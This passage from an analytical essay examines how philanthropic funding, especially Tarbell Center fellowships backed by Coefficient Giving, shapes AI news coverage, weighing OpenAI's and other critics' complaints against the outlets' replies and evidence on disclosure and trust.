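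OpenAI was right about the disclosure. If a story accuses a company of bullying a nonprofit, readers should know that the nonprofit helps pay the reporter's salary. Many commercial newsrooms have no rule requiring this. Columbia Journalism Review cites a 2023 survey by NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, and two partners, which found that 72 percent of 138 for-profit newsrooms that had accepted grants had no policy on disclosing funders, while 68 percent of 293 nonprofit newsrooms had a written one.

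The story's central facts held up, though. The Decoder covered the same subpoenas, and in its report OpenAI executive Jason Kwon said that having a sheriff deliver a subpoena was standard procedure. He disputed the motive but didn't deny that OpenAI had sent them. Tyler Johnston, who founded one of the nonprofits, said OpenAI had demanded all its communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. He said he would happily have told the company that Musk wasn't funding him if it had asked. OpenAI's subpoenas and its complaint to NBC were both about who was paying its critics.

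If Tarbell's money affected the story at all, it probably affected the decision to cover the subpoenas or the weight given to the nonprofits' interpretation of them. A reporter on NBC's own payroll might have made the same choices.

### The critics' case

Donors can influence the news without anyone printing anything false, and the Washington Examiner based its November 2025 criticism of Tarbell on this. It reviewed articles by that year's fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics, often covered from angles that safety advocates favour. It also noted that NBC had announced major layoffs a month after taking on a fellow whose salary it didn't have to pay. Tarbell's annual intake had grown from seven fellows to 16. If newsrooms cut the reporters they pay for and keep the ones a donor pays for, the donor's favourite subject will take up more of the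 news, even if every article is fair.

The Examiner's review of the articles is less persuasive than that argument. It gave no counts and did not compare the fellows with other technology reporters, who also write a lot about safety and regulation. Its examples included eating disorders, cheating and the energy use of data centres, which worry plenty of people who have never heard of effective altruism. It also discounted favourable stories about AI because the same authors often wrote negative ones, as most reporters who cover a large industry do.

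The Examiner also criticised The Argument, a centre-left outlet that resembles Asterisk more closely than a fellowship does. Open Philanthropy gave The Argument $1 million in June 2025. The outlet later published "We need to be able to sue AI companies" and a positive review of a book arguing that AI companies are risking human extinction. But the grant was for journalism about abundance, progress and economic growth, and the outlet's writers might have taken the same positions on AI without it.

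*$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, published by Dossier, a newsletter hostile to AI regulation, takes the argument further. It says that entities related to Dustin Moskovitz support think tanks that draft AI rules, groups that lobby for those rules and now journalists who cover both. It acknowledges that Tarbell has independent judges for grant applications and requires a disclosure on each funded story, but gives these safeguards little credit. The tone is mocking, but the objection is serious, since Coefficient Giving does fund both Transformer and some of the groups Transformer quotes.

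By September 2026, the Examiner's accusation had changed, with Crozier now describing the backers of groups warning about AI as allies of Anthropic. Donors who sincerely fear AI would want reporters to be hard on Anthropic too, since it is building the technology they fear, whereas commercial allies would want reporters to spare it. Tani had found that Tarbell fellows wrote some stories critical of Anthropic and some critical of OpenAI, which fits sincere fear better than commercial loyalty.

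Tani's own criticism was milder. He thought the fellows had done interesting work and found real scoops, and that some of their stories were positive about AI. But he wrote that, with trust in the media at a record low, editors "may want to think twice" before taking on journalists paid by an organisation with an ideological point of view on such a big story. His argument doesn't depend on anyone finding an error, because an editor could trust a fellow's work completely and still lose readers who heard about the salary from a hostile source.

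Following this advice strictly would reward complaints. The more OpenAI's allies attacked Tarbell, the more reason editors would have to drop its fellows, regardless of what they had found.

Earlier in 2025, Semafor took a Tarbell fellow, then ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani disclosed this but did not explain it. He also asked a media ethics expert about the fellowships, but the expert declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

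### Publications that name their funder

OpenAI complained that readers did not know where the money came from. That complaint has less force against Transformer and Asterisk, which both name Coefficient Giving on their websites. Their subscribers have also chosen a specialist publication, while NBC's readers expect NBC to pay its reporters.

The criticism about choice of subjects applies more strongly to Transformer than to NBC. A fellow at NBC works for editors whom Tarbell doesn't pay, and they can reject an idea or ask for a tougher question. At Transformer, Tarbell pays the editors as well as the reporters. When another outlet, such as Politico, cites a Transformer scoop, its readers see Transformer's name but may miss the disclosure of its funder.

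Naming a funder also makes a critic's job easier. In an article about Jasmine Sun, 凤凰网 brought up Hashim's editorial *Jensen Huang should resign* (2026) and pointed out that Transformer's ethics page names Coefficient Giving as its main funder.

That information does not help much in judging whether Hashim was right. Fox Business host Larry Kudlow made the same demand the next day (Wilkens, 2026, *‘Step Down, Mr. Huang!’ Fox’s Larry Kudlow Urges Nvidia CEO to Resign*). President Trump had just defended Huang as a "very honorable man", so Kudlow was not following his own side. Readers can assess either man's argument by comparing what Huang said with what he knew at the time.

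凤凰网 also repeated a Fox News figure of more than $4.7 million for Coefficient Giving's support of Tarbell. Trace's page on the Tarbell Center lists nearly five times as much. The lower figure may be out of date, but readers who relied on it would underestimate how much Tarbell depends on one donor.

### The reply to the critics

Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told Tani that fellows and their host newsrooms had "total autonomy" and that Tarbell never directed assignments or angles. He found it telling that OpenAI had tried to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. A media executive whose outlet had worked with Tarbell agreed, and said OpenAI was looking for a conspiracy when it should have examined itself.

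Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's director of communications, said the organisation had no involvement in coverage decisions. She described its outlook on AI as "a common-sense view" that the technology could speed up science and economic growth but also pose unprecedented risks. Bajekal used to be executive editor of Time, which has had four Tarbell fellows. She presumably knows what editorial independence requires, but her career is another example of how closely these organisations are connected.

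Some of the support for Tarbell comes from people with less reason to defend it. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media told Tani that fellows worked under those newsrooms' editors. Even the Washington Examiner acknowledged that host outlets check fellows' stories the same way as any others.

A story about subpoenas is easy to judge on its facts, because the documents exist and OpenAI can answer for them. Transformer's December 2025 scoop about Governor Hochul's plans for the RAISE Act was harder to judge this way because it relied on unnamed sources. Readers couldn't check it when it came out, so Transformer's reputation mattered more.

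OpenAI is not a neutral critic of outside funding either. It has made the gifts to newsrooms that Tofel warned about, and in September OpenAI (2026) announced an initiative to provide tools, training and partnerships for journalism, starting with journalism schools at CUNY and Northwestern. If money from an organisation with a stake in the AI debate makes reporting suspect, OpenAI's money should too. OpenAI also has far more to gain financially from favourable coverage than the Future of Life Institute does, though none of this excuses NBC's late disclosure.

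An independent measure of accuracy would settle some of these arguments. According to the Pulitzer Center, Peter Thiel and others are backing The Primary, a venture that proposes to rank journalists by the "rigor" of their reporting. But Thiel is a technology investor, so readers would have the same questions about the people doing the ranking.

### Experiments on disclosure and trust

The most relevant question is whether people trust an article about AI less after learning that a donor worried about catastrophic risk paid for it. Researchers have apparently not tested this, though they have tested related questions.

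The closest experiment concerned nonprofit news in general. Janet Coats and Brittany Shaughnessy described it in a 2024 article for Poynter, a journalism institute. In an online survey of a demographically representative group of American adults, they varied whether a label said an article came from a nonprofit or a for-profit news organisation. The label did not affect how credible people found the reporting or whether they wanted to return to the source. The Poynter article does not mention AI coverage.

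It also gives no sample size or margin of error, and both matter when a study finds no effect. If a label reduced the share of readers who trusted an article from 50 to 45 percent, an experiment with 400 people in each group would miss that fall about seven times in ten. An 80 percent chance of detecting it would require nearly 1,600 people in each group.

Readers who learn that a publisher is a nonprofit know its tax status, but not who the donor is or what the donor believes. They might react more strongly if they learned that the main donor feared human extinction.

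*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared detailed and one-line disclosures, although these covered newsrooms' use of AI rather than their funding. Detailed disclosures reduced trust, as measured by a questionnaire and by how many readers subscribed, while one-line disclosures did not. Both kinds made readers more likely to check the sources, but detailed ones had a larger effect. About two-thirds of participants still said they preferred detailed disclosures.

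If funding disclosures work the same way, a short note like NBC's would reduce trust in a newsroom only a little, while a full account of a donor's beliefs would reduce it more. That loss might be worth accepting, since readers who check sources are harder to mislead. But people may feel quite differently about a donor with a stake in the coverage than about a software tool.

Openness can also bring in money. Trusting News, a group that encourages journalists to explain their work, ran an experiment with the fact-checking site PolitiFact. It divided readers of PolitiFact's weekly email into groups to test donation appeals and information about how the site operates. Trusting News' *What PolitiFact learned about making money and earning trust* presents the result as a case of transparency leading people to spend more on journalism. These readers already liked PolitiFact enough to receive its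 emails, so sceptics might not respond as well.

None of these experiments compared subscriptions with advertising or grants, so they can't show whether readers trust Timothy B. Lee more because subscribers pay most of his income, or whether they trust him less because he decided to sell advertisements.

### The same questions for reader-funded writers

Reader-funded writers attract fewer complaints about money because critics have no single payer to blame. But these writers often have less help with accuracy. Understanding AI has no separate editor to question drafts before publication. Lee and Kai Williams may well edit each other, but two colleagues who share a business are likely to share some blind spots. Zvi Mowshowitz, who admits that he can't fully check everything, has no colleague to edit his work.

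Jasmine Sun counts the lack of outside editing at her newsletter as independence. It protects her from interference by a donor or owner, but it also means that nobody has the job of telling her when she is wrong.

Readers catch some errors for free. Many subscribers to an AI newsletter know the subject well, and a specialist who spots an error can reply to the email or leave a comment. But people are more likely to challenge a claim they dislike than one that confirms what they already think, so a writer who depends on subscribers is most likely to hear about the errors that annoy them and may keep repeating the ones they like. An unwelcome correction could also lead some subscribers to cancel, while a foundation that makes grants every year or two would probably not react to a single article.

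Advertising is another source of pressure. Tani noted that independent creators often sell their own ads while writing about companies and products, and compared this with newsrooms' growing willingness to take outside money. Lee's rules on sponsors reduce the problem, but he has to enforce them himself.

Tarbell's money has now reached another writer who lives mainly on subscriptions. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that "Machine Gods", the show that received $480,000, is an NPR video podcast presented by Kevin Roose and Platformer's Casey Newton. The grant equals 4,800 subscriptions at $100 a year, although it has to support a whole show and Newton may receive only a small part of it. If Platformer covers a dispute between OpenAI and one of Tarbell's donors, its readers will have much the same reason to want a disclosure as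 NBC's readers did.

Even large newspapers with editors and written rules make mistakes of this kind. In June, *New York Times' Kristof quoted former campaign donors in columns* (Tani, 2026) reported on a columnist who had run for governor of Oregon. The New York Times had promised that he would disclose campaign donations from people he reported on.

### Professional standing

Editors at established outlets are better able than most readers to judge a journalist's work, and they risk their own reputations when they publish it. Their decisions are stronger evidence of the work's quality when they spend their own money than when they accept Tarbell's.

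| Decision | Who pays | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The Guardian published Shakeel Hashim's article on AI policy in September 2026 | Tarbell employs Hashim; any fee from the Guardian is unknown | Fairly good evidence that its editors respect him |
| The New York Times hired Jasmine Sun in November 2026 | The New York Times | Good evidence of her standing, which she built partly through her own newsletter |
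| Time has taken four Tarbell fellows | Tarbell | Some evidence of satisfaction, since Time kept taking them |
| NPR accepted two grants worth $730,000 | Tarbell | Weak evidence, because NPR received the money |
| Semafor ended its agreement with a fellow | Tarbell | Unclear, because Semafor gave no reason |

The Guardian had hosted a Tarbell fellow, so its editors could judge Hashim with some knowledge of his employer. But an editor may publish an opinion article because it is timely and well argued, without endorsing the rest of the author's reporting.

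The New York Times made a larger commitment to Sun by hiring her. Editor and Publisher's *The New York Times announces new hires in Opinion* called her "a leading voice on AI". Her appointment shows that a writer can reach a major newspaper after working without an editor. However, she had also received grants, so it is weak evidence of what subscriptions alone can do.

If another outlet confirmed a Transformer story for itself, its follow-up reporting would be better evidence of Transformer's accuracy than either of these. A citation that only repeats Transformer's claim shows that another newsroom trusted it. Transformer's list of outlets that have cited it does not distinguish those that confirmed its reporting from those that only repeated it.

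Established outlets can work with Tarbell and still treat it as an interested party. In *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, Tani (2026) called it a nonprofit "close to the AI safety movement" before naming it. NBC could have disclosed Tarbell's leanings just as briefly in its original story.
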